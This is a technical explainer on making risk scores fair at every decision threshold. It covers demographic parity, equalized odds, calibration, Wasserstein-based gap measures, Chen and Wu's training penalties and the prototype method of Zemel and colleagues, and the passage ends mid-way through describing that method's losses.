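# Fair representation learning and post-processing as ways to make scores fair at every decision threshold

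## What is a fair score, and at which stages can it be made fair?

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use statistical models to give people scores that estimate how likely they are to repay a loan, be arrested again or fall ill. Algorithmic fairness is the field of computer science and statistics that studies whether these scores, and the decisions people make with them, treat groups such as women and men differently, and what developers can do about it. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a cut-off, and a model that appears fair at one cut-off can appear unfair at another. Some researchers have therefore tried to make scores fair at every cut-off. In fair representation learning, developers re-encode the data about each person so that it no longer reveals the person's group, then train the model on the re-encoded data. In post-processing, they adjust the model's scores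 without changing the model.

### From an applicant to a decision

A woman applies for a loan. The lender knows her income, debts, years in her job and late payments, which are her features $X$. Her sex is the protected attribute $A$, the group membership on which the decision should not depend, in a sense that the criteria below define. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if she will repay and 0 if she will default, and nobody knows it yet. A model trained on past borrowers turns her features into a score $R$ between 0 and 1. Ideally, this score would be the share of repayers among all applicants with exactly her features, $r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$. No lender has enough past borrowers to count that share for every combination of features, so training can only approximate it, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

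Suppose her score $R$ is 0.8. The lender lends if $R > t$, where $t$ is a threshold, and the decision $\hat Y$ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the lender. If both cost the same, it is 1/2, and she gets the loan. Barocas and colleagues also consider a lender for whom a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending then pays on average only if $r > 6(1-r)$, so the threshold is 6/7, about 0.86, and she is refused.

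Two measures of predictive quality recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the decision matches the outcome, $P(\hat Y = Y)$. It depends on the threshold, and it can be high even for a useless model. For example, a forecast that nobody will die in traffic next year is right about almost everyone. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC), does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of repayers who get a loan) against the false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one) as the threshold $t$ varies across the scale.

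### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

Removing sex from the list of features usually doesn't keep a model from using it, because the model can predict it from other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss removing the attribute $A$ as "fairness through unawareness" and reject the idea because of these redundant encodings. For example, the income dataset *Adult* (1996), in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has a column for sex and another for relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting only the sex column hides very little. ZIP codes can encode race in the same way, an example given in Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

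Many features that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it accurately, so removing only the obvious proxies is not enough either. Suppose two groups are the same size, and each feature is normally distributed within each group, with means that differ between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the features are independent within each group, the best possible guess of a person's group is right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with a hundred, and 98% with four hundred. A browsing history easily contains that many weak signals. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which slightly raise the probability that a user is female. If the original model relied on group membership, a model retrained without it will often infer it from the remaining features and produce nearly the same scores.

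### Three criteria on one table

If inspecting the inputs is not enough, we can compare the model's outputs between groups. The table below shows 200 invented applicants, 100 in each group, scored by a crude model that gives only two scores. The lender sets the threshold at $t = 0.5$, so everyone with a score of 0.8 gets a loan.

| Group $A$ | Score $R$ | Repaid ($Y=1$) | Defaulted ($Y=0$) | Total |
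|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The base rate $\pi_a$, the share of group $a$ whose true outcome is positive, is 35% in group 0 and 65% in group 1. Accuracy is 80% and AUROC is about 0.75 in both groups, so someone who checked only predictive quality by group would find no disparity.

**Demographic parity** (also statistical parity, or independence) holds if each group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

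$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

Here the rates are 25% and 75%. Researchers usually report the violation as a difference (0.5) or as a ratio (one third). According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), research convention treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule from US employment law. One can also require the score itself to be statistically independent of the group, written $R \perp A$, and the criterion then holds at every threshold that both groups share.

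People who favour demographic parity tend to hold that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, when base rates differ, parity rules out even perfectly accurate decisions. A lender who knew every outcome in the table would lend to 35% of one group and 65% of the other.

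**Equalized odds** (also separation) answers both objections by comparing only people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = 1) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

With $y = 1$ this equates the true positive rates, and with $y = 0$ the false positive rates. In the table, 20 of the 35 repayers in group 0 get a loan (57%), against 60 of 65 in group 1 (92%). Among defaulters the rates are 5 of 65 (8%) and 15 of 35 (43%). Both kinds of error favour group 1. A weaker version, equal opportunity, equates the true positive rates alone. Both criteria treat the recorded outcome $Y$ as a measure of what people deserve, so matching error rates does little good if the record reflects past injustice.

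**Calibration by group** holds if, among people given score $r$, a share $r$ has the positive outcome in every group:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, A = a) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } a.$$

The invented model is exactly calibrated in both groups. Among applicants with a score of 0.8, 20 of 25 in group 0 and 60 of 75 in group 1 repaid. Among those with a score of 0.2, 15 of 75 in group 0 and 5 of 25 in group 1 repaid. A loan officer can therefore interpret a score the same way for applicants from either group. Ordinary training often produces calibration within each group, at least roughly, provided that the features reveal the group. Barocas and colleagues found it in an off-the-shelf income model trained on US census data without any fairness step. Requiring calibration would therefore change little about current practice.

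When base rates differ, no two of the three criteria can hold together except in degenerate cases, such as a perfect predictor (which can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration) or a score unrelated to the outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a well-known version of this for calibration and equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome. It also showed that these conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

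### Before, during or after training

Whichever criterion a developer chooses, there are three places to pursue it.

Pre-processing changes the data before any model is trained, by reweighting people, resampling them or transforming their features. It needs training records that include $A$, and usually $Y$ as well if the changed data is to stay useful for prediction. It can be done without knowing which model will be trained on the data.

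In-processing changes the training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives its two standard forms. Let $L(h)$ be the prediction error of a model $h$ on the training data. The developer either minimises $L(h)$ subject to a cap on unfairness, $\Delta(h) \le \tau$, or minimises a weighted sum,

$$L(h) + \lambda\, \Omega(h),$$

where $\Omega(h)$ measures unfairness and $\lambda$ sets its price. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. The developer needs $X$, $A$ and $Y$ for the training population and control over the training code, which is often the harder thing to get. Narla points out that in practice a vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or a company may receive predictions with no view of how the model works.

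Post-processing changes the scores or thresholds of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues need a joint sample of $R$, $A$ and $Y$ to design their adjustment, but only $R$ and $A$ to apply it to a new person. Demographic parity doesn't depend on $Y$, so $R$ and $A$ are enough to enforce it, though without $Y$ nobody can measure how the change affects accuracy. In the table, the lender could draw lots and lend to 50 of the 75 high scorers in group 1, and in group 0 to all 25 high scorers plus 25 of the 75 low scorers. Each group then gets loans at a rate of 50%, and expected accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. A rule like this is attribute-aware because it uses $A$ to decide on a new person, unlike an attribute-blind rule. Critics usually object that post-processing openly applies different standards to different groups.

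Published counts differ, so it is unclear which stage researchers favour. In a 2024 review of 341 studies, Hort and colleagues counted 212 publications under in-processing, 123 under pre-processing and 56 under post-processing (cited by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026, in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*). *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that post-processing was the most common, with 45 of 95 studies. But its definition of post-processing includes any task after a model's deployment, which probably explains some of the difference.

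### What a representation is

A representation $Z$ describes a person's features in a new form, usually a shorter list of numbers, which a model receives in place of the original features. A fair representation contains little or no information about $A$ but is still useful for predicting $Y$.

One simple way to build a fair representation by hand is to replace each applicant's income with its rank within the applicant's own group, so that someone who earns more than 70% of that group gets 0.70. The ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, so a rank on its own doesn't reveal the applicant's group. Debt can be ranked the same way, but the two ranks together may still reveal the group. If high earners carry large debts in one group and small debts in the other, a high income rank with a low debt rank suggests that the applicant belongs to the second group. This is a reason to have a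 learning algorithm transform all the features jointly rather than one at a time.

If $Z$ as a whole is independent of $A$, then any score computed from $Z$ alone, $R = g(Z)$, is also independent of $A$, because the set of $Z$ values that leads to a given score is equally common in every group. This is the attraction of the approach, since it holds for any function $g$, including one that somebody else trains later for another purpose. Independence alone is not enough, because a $Z$ that gives everyone the same number is independent of $A$ but predicts nothing.

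Representation learning can count as pre-processing or in-processing, depending on whether $Z$ is learned before the predictor or together with it. Benítez-Peña and colleagues list it under pre-processing, whereas *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) uses a representation learned inside the predictor as its example of in-processing. The 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, which started the field, could be classed as either.

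### The datasets that keep coming back

Experiments rely mostly on three old benchmarks. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveys work from 2014 to mid-2021 and counts 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit.

- Adult holds 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year.
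- German Credit describes people who took loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict who paid every instalment on time. Many papers use sex as the protected attribute here, although one code in the data covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover it.
- COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica got hold of the scores that over 7,000 arrested people in one Florida county, Broward, had received in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. The outcome reflects policing as well as crime, since it records arrests and not offences.

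The 50,000-dollar income line in Adult is a bigger problem than the dataset's age. This line defines the outcome $Y$ and is unrelated to the decision threshold $t$. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset from census sources and varied the line. It lay at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly nine in ten people in those two groups therefore have the negative outcome, and a plain model is more accurate for them (91.4% and 92.7%) than overall (85%), the reverse of the usual pattern. When Ding and colleagues moved the line towards 25,000 dollars, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more. How much accuracy a fairness method loses on Adult thus depends partly on an income line chosen in the 1990s. They released newer census datasets to replace Adult, through a software package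 called folktables. Five years later, Narla still finds that most empirical studies test on a single dataset, often one of the old three.

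## When does a score stay fair at every threshold?

A lender who has checked demographic parity at one threshold can't assume that it holds at another. Suppose a model scores eight applicants, four from each group, and the lender considers three thresholds:

| Group $A$ | Scores $R$ | Mean | Selected at $t=0.3$ | Selected at $t=0.5$ | Selected at $t=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
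| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At $t = 0.5$, demographic parity holds exactly and the mean scores match. If the lender runs short of money and raises the threshold to 0.7, nobody in group 0 gets a loan, while half of group 1 still does. Lowering it to 0.3 creates an equally large gap in favour of group 0. The same model produces all three results because group 0's scores cluster in the middle of the scale and group 1's lie towards the ends, and half of each group happens to score above 0.5.

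### Why thresholds move

Thresholds can change over time. A lender's best threshold depends on what a default costs, which changes with the economy. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of universities, which have different numbers of places and applicants each year. Decision-makers can also apply several thresholds to the same score at once. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) describes a radiologist who uses different thresholds for different treatments, and a bank that sets interest rates by credit score.

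Often the people who build a score don't choose the threshold. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, cite COMPAS, which one organisation developed to support decisions that others make. They work at SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which is in the same position. Firms also use some scores to set prices, without applying a threshold.

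Fairness at every threshold is guaranteed only when the same threshold applies to everybody. In another example from Han and colleagues, a doctor adjusts the threshold for diagnosing a disease to a patient's family history. If a family history of the disease is more common in one group, the two groups can get diagnoses at different rates even when their scores have exactly the same distribution, because the threshold is now correlated with group membership.

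A guarantee of fairness at every threshold also covers only one population. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024) warn in *AdapFair* that a model can lose its fairness after deployment when the people it scores differ from those in its training data. Such drift can break parity at many thresholds at once.

### Parity at every threshold means independence

Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, gave the requirement its name. Threshold-invariant demographic parity holds if

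$$P(R > t \mid A = 0) = P(R > t \mid A = 1) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and threshold-invariant equalized odds holds if

$$P(R > t \mid Y = y, A = 0) = P(R > t \mid Y = y, A = 1) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and for } y = 0, 1.$$

A year earlier, *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) defined strong demographic parity as independence of the score from the group, $R \perp A$. This is the same condition as threshold-invariant demographic parity.

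Let $F_a(t) = P(R \le t \mid A = a)$ be the share of group $a$ with a score of at most $t$. The selection rate at $t$ is $1 - F_a(t)$, so parity at every threshold means that $F_0(t) = F_1(t)$ for every $t$. $F_a$ determines the whole distribution of scores in group $a$. For example, the share with scores in $(s, t]$ is $F_a(t) - F_a(s)$. If $F_0 = F_1$, scores therefore have the same distribution in both groups, which is what $R \perp A$ means. Conversely, if $R \perp A$, the groups have equal selection rates at every threshold.

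Independence also covers decisions more complicated than a single cut-off. If a bank sorts customers into five price bands by score alone, any given band will contain the same fraction of one group as of the other.

Real scores are never exactly independent of the group, but near-independence still limits the gap in selection rates. Chen and Wu suppose that the density curves of the two groups' scores differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every point between 0 and 1. The gap at threshold $t$ is the difference between the areas under the two curves to the right of $t$, so it is at most $\epsilon(1-t)$. Both curves have a total area of 1, so the areas to the left of $t$ differ by the same amount, which is at most $\epsilon t$. The gap is therefore at most $\epsilon/2$, whichever threshold the lender picks.

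For equalized odds, the same proof applies separately to people who repay and people who default, and the condition becomes $R \perp A \mid Y$. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) defines demographic parity for decisions as independence of $\hat Y$ from $A$, and equalized odds as the same independence given $Y$. Threshold invariance applies these conditions to the score $R$ instead of the decision $\hat Y$.

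The two criteria still conflict when base rates differ. If 35% of one group and 65% of the other repay, lending to 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group satisfies equalized odds, but the selection rates are $0.35 \times 0.8 + 0.65 \times 0.2 = 41\%$ and $0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.2 = 59\%$.

### Measuring unfairness across thresholds

Write $G(t)$ for the absolute gap in selection rates at threshold $t$. A natural summary is its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each equally likely:

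$$\int_0^1 G(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 |F_0(t) - F_1(t)|\,dt.$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.5 over thresholds with a total width of 0.4, 0.25 over a total width of 0.3, and zero elsewhere, so its average is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.275$.

This average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' scores, which is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match the other's. In the example, the average is smallest when each score in group 0 moves to the score of the same rank in group 1. The distances are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and their mean is again 0.275.

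We can see why the two numbers agree by pairing people from the two groups in any way. A pair straddles a threshold $t$ if one score is above it and the other is below. The share of pairs that straddle $t$ must be at least $G(t)$ for the groups' selection rates to differ by that much. A randomly chosen threshold falls between a pair's two scores with probability equal to the distance between them, so the average distance in any pairing is at least the average of $G$. When people are paired in order of score, all the pairs that straddle a given threshold have their higher score in the same group. Their share is then exactly $G(t)$, so this pairing reaches the minimum.

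Jiang and colleagues proved the identity and gave an interpretation useful to lenders. If group 0's applicants were given the scores of their partners in group 1, 27.5% of the decisions about them would change, averaged over thresholds. Becker and colleagues extended the identity to equalized odds. The distance between the two groups' scores among repayers gives the average gap in true positive rates, and the distance among defaulters gives the average gap in false positive rates.

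Han and colleagues call this average the area between the cumulative distribution curves. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) uses the area under the discrimination curve, which is the mean of $G$ over 100 equally spaced thresholds, so it approximates the Wasserstein-1 distance.

If the average gap is zero, then $R \perp A$, because a gap at any one threshold persists over at least a short range above it, which makes the average positive. A small average is less reassuring. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) warns that large gaps at some thresholds can be "averaged away", so it plots the gap at 20 separate thresholds. The alternative is to use the largest gap, as Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, where demographic parity for a score requires the largest gap over all thresholds to be zero. The two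 measures agree on which scores are perfectly fair, but they can rank imperfect scores very differently.

The next table compares five measures on three sets of scores. The first is the example above. In the second, the same eight people have new scores in the same order: 0.04, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.96 in group 0, and 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 in group 1. In the third, everyone in group 0 scores 0.60 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.65.

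| Measure | Example | Example, rescaled | 0.60 against 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at $t = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in mean scores | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average gap, thresholds equally likely | 0.275 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average gap, thresholds drawn from applicants' scores | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third set has an average gap of only 0.05, yet a threshold of 0.62 gives loans to all of group 1 and nobody in group 0. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as approximately fair if its average gap is at most $\epsilon$, so the third set would count as approximately fair with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The paper offers auditors a statistical test of whether a larger gap in a sample could be due to chance. The test also requires the decisions to bring a minimum expected benefit.

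Another weakness of the plain average is that rescaling the scores can change it without changing the ranking. Here it falls from 0.275 to 0.03, yet a lender who moves the threshold from 0.7 to its new equivalent, 0.97, still selects 0% and 50%. Becker and colleagues point out that a company could hide bias this way without losing accuracy. They propose the measure in the table's fourth row, which draws the threshold from people's actual scores, so it depends only on their ranks.

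The choice of how to weight thresholds also matters on real data. For a logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the average gap is 0.161 in true positive rates and 0.118 in false positive rates when all thresholds are equally likely. When thresholds are weighted by the distribution of people's scores, the gaps are 0.107 and 0.164, so the false positive gap becomes the larger one. Most people in Adult have low scores, so this version puts more weight on low thresholds. It seems the better default when nobody knows which thresholds decision-makers will use, but a lender who will only consider thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 should inspect the gaps in that range instead.

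Many studies report only the gap in mean scores or the gap at $t = 0.5$. A group's mean score is the average of its selection rates over all thresholds, so the gap in means can't exceed the average gap. But it can be smaller, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the means, as they do in the example. For example, Han and colleagues trained a neural network on ACS-Employment, one of the newer US census datasets, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's mean scores. The penalty reduced the difference in means by 94%, from 0.067 with an ordinary network to 0.004, but reduced the average gap over thresholds only from 0.071 to 0.033.

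Equalising selection rates at one threshold can widen the average gap across all thresholds. Jiang and colleagues adapted Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method by adding a constant to each group's scores, chosen to equalise selection rates at $t = 0.5$. The gap at 0.5 shrank on all four of their datasets. The average gap, summed over all pairs of groups, fell on German Credit and on a dataset of crime in US communities, but rose from 0.81 to 1.06 on Adult and from 0.61 to 1.06 on a bank marketing dataset. For example, suppose group 0 scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and group 1 scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Adding 0.3 to every score in group 0 gives both groups a selection rate of 25% at $t = 0.5$. But it also moves group 0's three low scorers to 0.4 while group 1's stay at 0.1, so the average gap rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

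Comparing AUROC between groups doesn't solve the problem either, because lowering everybody's score in one group by the same amount leaves that group's ROC curve unchanged. In the COMPAS scores, Becker and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.016 between the ROC curves of Black and white defendants. But with the same threshold for both groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend were on average 16 percentage points less likely to get a favourable score than white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, the gap was 15 points in the same direction.

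### From a fair representation to a fair score

A developer could try to match the scores directly, or could make the representation $Z$ independent of the group and let the scores follow. If $Z \perp A$, any score $R = g(Z)$ is independent of the group too, and the proof takes one line. Fix a threshold $t$, and let $B_t$ be the set of representations $z$ with $g(z) > t$. Then

$$P(R > t \mid A = a) = P(Z \in B_t \mid A = a) = P(Z \in B_t).$$

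The second step uses $Z \perp A$. The result doesn't depend on $a$, and $t$ was arbitrary, so selection rates match at every threshold.

The proof holds even if $g$ is trained on biased outcomes or adds random noise that is independent of the pair $(Z, A)$. But $g$ must have no inputs other than $Z$ and this noise. If a lender also inputs the applicant's number of late payments, the guarantee no longer holds, even if late payments are equally common in both groups, because $Z$ and late payments together may reveal the group, as income and debt ranks can.

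For equalized odds, the representation has to be independent of the group among people with the same outcome. If $Z \perp A \mid Y$ and $R = g(Z)$, then

$$P(R > t \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(Z \in B_t \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(Z \in B_t \mid Y = y),$$

so true and false positive rates match at every threshold. A developer has to choose between the two kinds of representation when base rates differ. If $Z \perp A \mid Y$, the share of group $a$ with a representation in a set $B$ is

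$$\pi_a P(Z \in B \mid Y = 1) + (1 - \pi_a) P(Z \in B \mid Y = 0).$$

When $\pi_0 \ne \pi_1$, this is equal in both groups only if $B$ is equally common among repayers and defaulters. A representation that satisfied both conditions would have to meet this requirement for every $B$, so it would be useless for predicting repayment.

A score $R$ can be independent of a sensitive attribute even when the representation $Z$ it is computed from is not. Suppose $Z$ consists of an applicant's sex and an income rank that is independent of sex. A score computed only from the income rank is independent of sex, but another developer could use the same $Z$ to build a score from the applicant's sex.

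Huang and colleagues use this difference between the two conditions. Their method, AdapFair, transforms the input data of an existing classifier so that its outputs have similar distributions in both groups, but lets the transformed data themselves differ between groups. They argue that forcing the data to match would change them more than necessary and reduce accuracy. However, a different classifier applied to the same transformed data is not guaranteed to be fair.

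### Training a score for every threshold

Chen and Wu match the two groups' score distributions during training. They minimise the usual prediction error plus $\lambda\,\Omega$, where $\Omega$ measures how much the distributions differ. $\Omega$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, summed in both directions. They estimate it in two ways.

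The first divides the scale into bins. If $q_{aj}$ is the share of group $a$ in bin $j$, then

$$\Omega = \sum_j (q_{0j} - q_{1j}) \log \frac{q_{0j}}{q_{1j}}.$$

Chen and Wu count each person towards every bin, with a weight that declines smoothly as the person's score gets further from the bin's centre. If each person counted towards only one bin, a tiny change in a score would usually leave every count the same, so the training algorithm would have no direction in which to improve.

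The second way is cheaper. It assumes that the raw scores, before the model squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, are normally distributed in each group with mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$. Then

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2+\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2+\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}-2\right),$$

which is zero exactly when the means and variances match. This penalty would notice the problem in the eight-person example, where the means are equal but the spreads are not. It would miss two distributions of different shape with the same mean and variance. For equalized odds, both versions compute $\Omega$ separately for each outcome and add the results.

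Chen and Wu tested the two penalties, each with three types of classifier (logistic regression and two support vector machines), on the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data. Their models predicted reoffending from age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, and used race only during training. They compared the results with those of methods that Zafar and colleagues published in 2017, which constrain a classifier for its default threshold. Chen and Wu set $\lambda$ so that accuracy was similar, then moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 and recorded how much the gap varied.

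| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap at default threshold | Range of gap, $t$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | Standard deviation of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demographic parity* | | | | |
| No constraint | 68.4% | 0.225 | 0.145 | 0.044 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 57.4% | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| Chen and Wu, six classifiers | 56.2–58.4% | 0.035–0.075 | 0.057–0.098 | 0.014–0.024 |
| *Equalized odds* | | | | |
| No constraint | 68.4% | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.037 |
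| Zafar and colleagues | 63.2% | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| Chen and Wu, six classifiers | 62.7–63.3% | 0.096–0.137 | 0.040–0.109 | 0.009–0.029 |

For demographic parity, the penalties clearly beat having no constraint, but they are only slightly better than Zafar and colleagues' single-threshold method. The standard deviation is at best 0.014, against 0.024 for the older method, and for four of the six classifiers the gap covers a wider range than it does under that method. One likely reason is that the older method aligns the groups' average scores, which also brings the two distributions together at other thresholds if their shapes are already similar. All the constrained classifiers are also much less accurate, at about 57% compared with 68.4% without a constraint.

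The benefit is clearer for equalized odds. The gap varies less across thresholds for all six classifiers than for the single-threshold method, at about the same accuracy. Zafar and colleagues' constraint reduced the gap at the default threshold but made it vary more across thresholds than it did with no constraint.

The experiment uses one dataset and one random split, without error bars, so small differences between classifiers mean little. The standard deviation also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so it would be zero for a score that favoured one group by 20 percentage points at every threshold.

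A developer might instead impose parity at many thresholds separately. Jiang and colleagues found that constraining 21 thresholds rather than one reduced the average parity gap on German Credit and the crime data, but raised it from 0.17 to 0.20 on Adult and from 0.08 to 0.18 on the bank data. Penalizing the Wasserstein distance itself brought the gap to 0.05 or less on all four datasets. Measures of the whole distribution can also guide models that don't learn by small adjustments to a formula, such as decision trees. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) uses such a measure to build trees, and both the parity gap and its standard deviation across thresholds fell as the weight on fairness increased.

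## How did Zemel et al. learn a representation that hides group membership?

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by how closely they resemble each of a small number of typical people, called prototypes. Training places the prototypes so that both groups resemble each one equally on average, and a person's score depends only on these resemblances. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, credits the paper with introducing fair representation learning. The method brings the two groups' mean scores closer together, but it doesn't equalise selection rates at every threshold unless the lender assigns people to prototypes at random.

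### Ideas from *Fairness Through Awareness*

Two years earlier, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly, a principle called individual fairness. Dwork, Pitassi and Zemel co-wrote both papers.

The 2011 paper assumes that someone, perhaps a regulator, supplies a distance $d(x, x')$ that measures how different two people are for the task. The system assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over outcomes, then draws an outcome from it. Fairness requires that $M(x)$ and $M(x')$ differ by at most $d(x, x')$. For example, if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

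Dwork and colleagues also define demographic parity for a random system like this. It holds when the average of $M(x)$ is the same in both groups, so that a randomly chosen member of either group is equally likely to draw any given outcome. But they don't think parity is enough. An employer who wants to exclude a group could satisfy parity among interviewees by inviting the group's least qualified members, then cite their failure as a reason not to hire from the group.

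Zemel and colleagues kept the 2011 paper's random assignment, its parity of group averages, its goal of satisfying both kinds of fairness, and its idea that one party builds the representation and another uses it. Their formula for $M$ also has the same form as one in that paper, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the outcome's distance from the person.

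The 2011 method has to be given a distance between people, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Zemel and colleagues instead learn a simple distance from data. Their 2013 method also learns a formula for $M(x)$ that applies to anyone, whereas the 2011 method computes $M(x)$ only for a fixed list of people. However, the 2013 method gives up the strict guarantee of individual fairness. People with nearly identical features still get nearly identical values of $M$, but the method doesn't limit how quickly $M$ can change as features change.

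Before turning to prototypes, Zemel et al. planned to train the representation against an adversary, a second model that tries to predict $A$ from $Z$, according to Pitassi and Zemel's (2019) lecture slides, *Approaches to Fair Classification*. Training alternated between the two models and was unstable. If $Z$ can take only $K$ values, the developer can drop the adversary, because hiding $A$ then only requires matching $K$ probabilities between the groups.

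### From an applicant to a score

Each prototype $v_k$ is a point in the same space as people's features, so it looks like the record of an imaginary applicant. The probability that person $n$, with features $x_n$, belongs to prototype $k$ is

$$M_{n,k} = P(Z = k \mid x_n) = \frac{e^{-d(x_n, v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d(x_n, v_j)}}.$$

This formula, the softmax, turns the distances into positive numbers that add up to 1 and assigns the largest number to the nearest prototype.

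Suppose the features are income and debt, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Prototype 1 is $(1, -1)$, with high income and low debt, and prototype 2 is $(0, 1)$, with average income and high debt. An applicant with high income and average debt has $x = (1, 0)$. Her squared distance is $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$ from prototype 1 and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ from prototype 2, so she is assigned to prototype 1 with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-2}) = 0.73$ and to prototype 2 with probability 0.27.

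These two probabilities replace her original features. To check how much information they retain, the method reconstructs her features as a weighted average of the prototypes:

$$\hat x_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{n,k}\, v_k.$$

Here this gives $0.73 \times (1, -1) + 0.27 \times (0, 1) = (0.73, -0.46)$, compared with her true features of $(1, 0)$.

Her score is a weighted average too. Each prototype has a value $w_k$ between 0 and 1, which training also chooses, and

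$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{n,k}\, w_k.$$

If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, her score is $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.3 = 0.74$.

The developer chooses the number of prototypes. According to *Learning Fair Representation*, a slide presentation about the paper, Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30, and found that more prototypes improved accuracy but made the results less fair. This is expected because a single prototype would give everyone the same representation, and each additional one lets $M$ describe people in more detail, including details that differ between the groups.

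### The three losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

$$L = \lambda_z L_z + \lambda_x L_x + \lambda_y L_y.$$

The first is the parity loss. Let $\bar M_{a,k}$ be the average of $M_{n,k}$ over everyone in group $a$. Then

$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \bar M_{0,k} - \bar M_{1,k} \right|,$$

which is zero if the groups have the same average probability for every prototype. The second is the reconstruction loss,

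$$L_x = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat x_n \rVert^2.$$

The applicant above contributes $(1 - 0.73)^2 + (0 + 0.46)^2 \approx 0.29$ to it. The third is the prediction loss,

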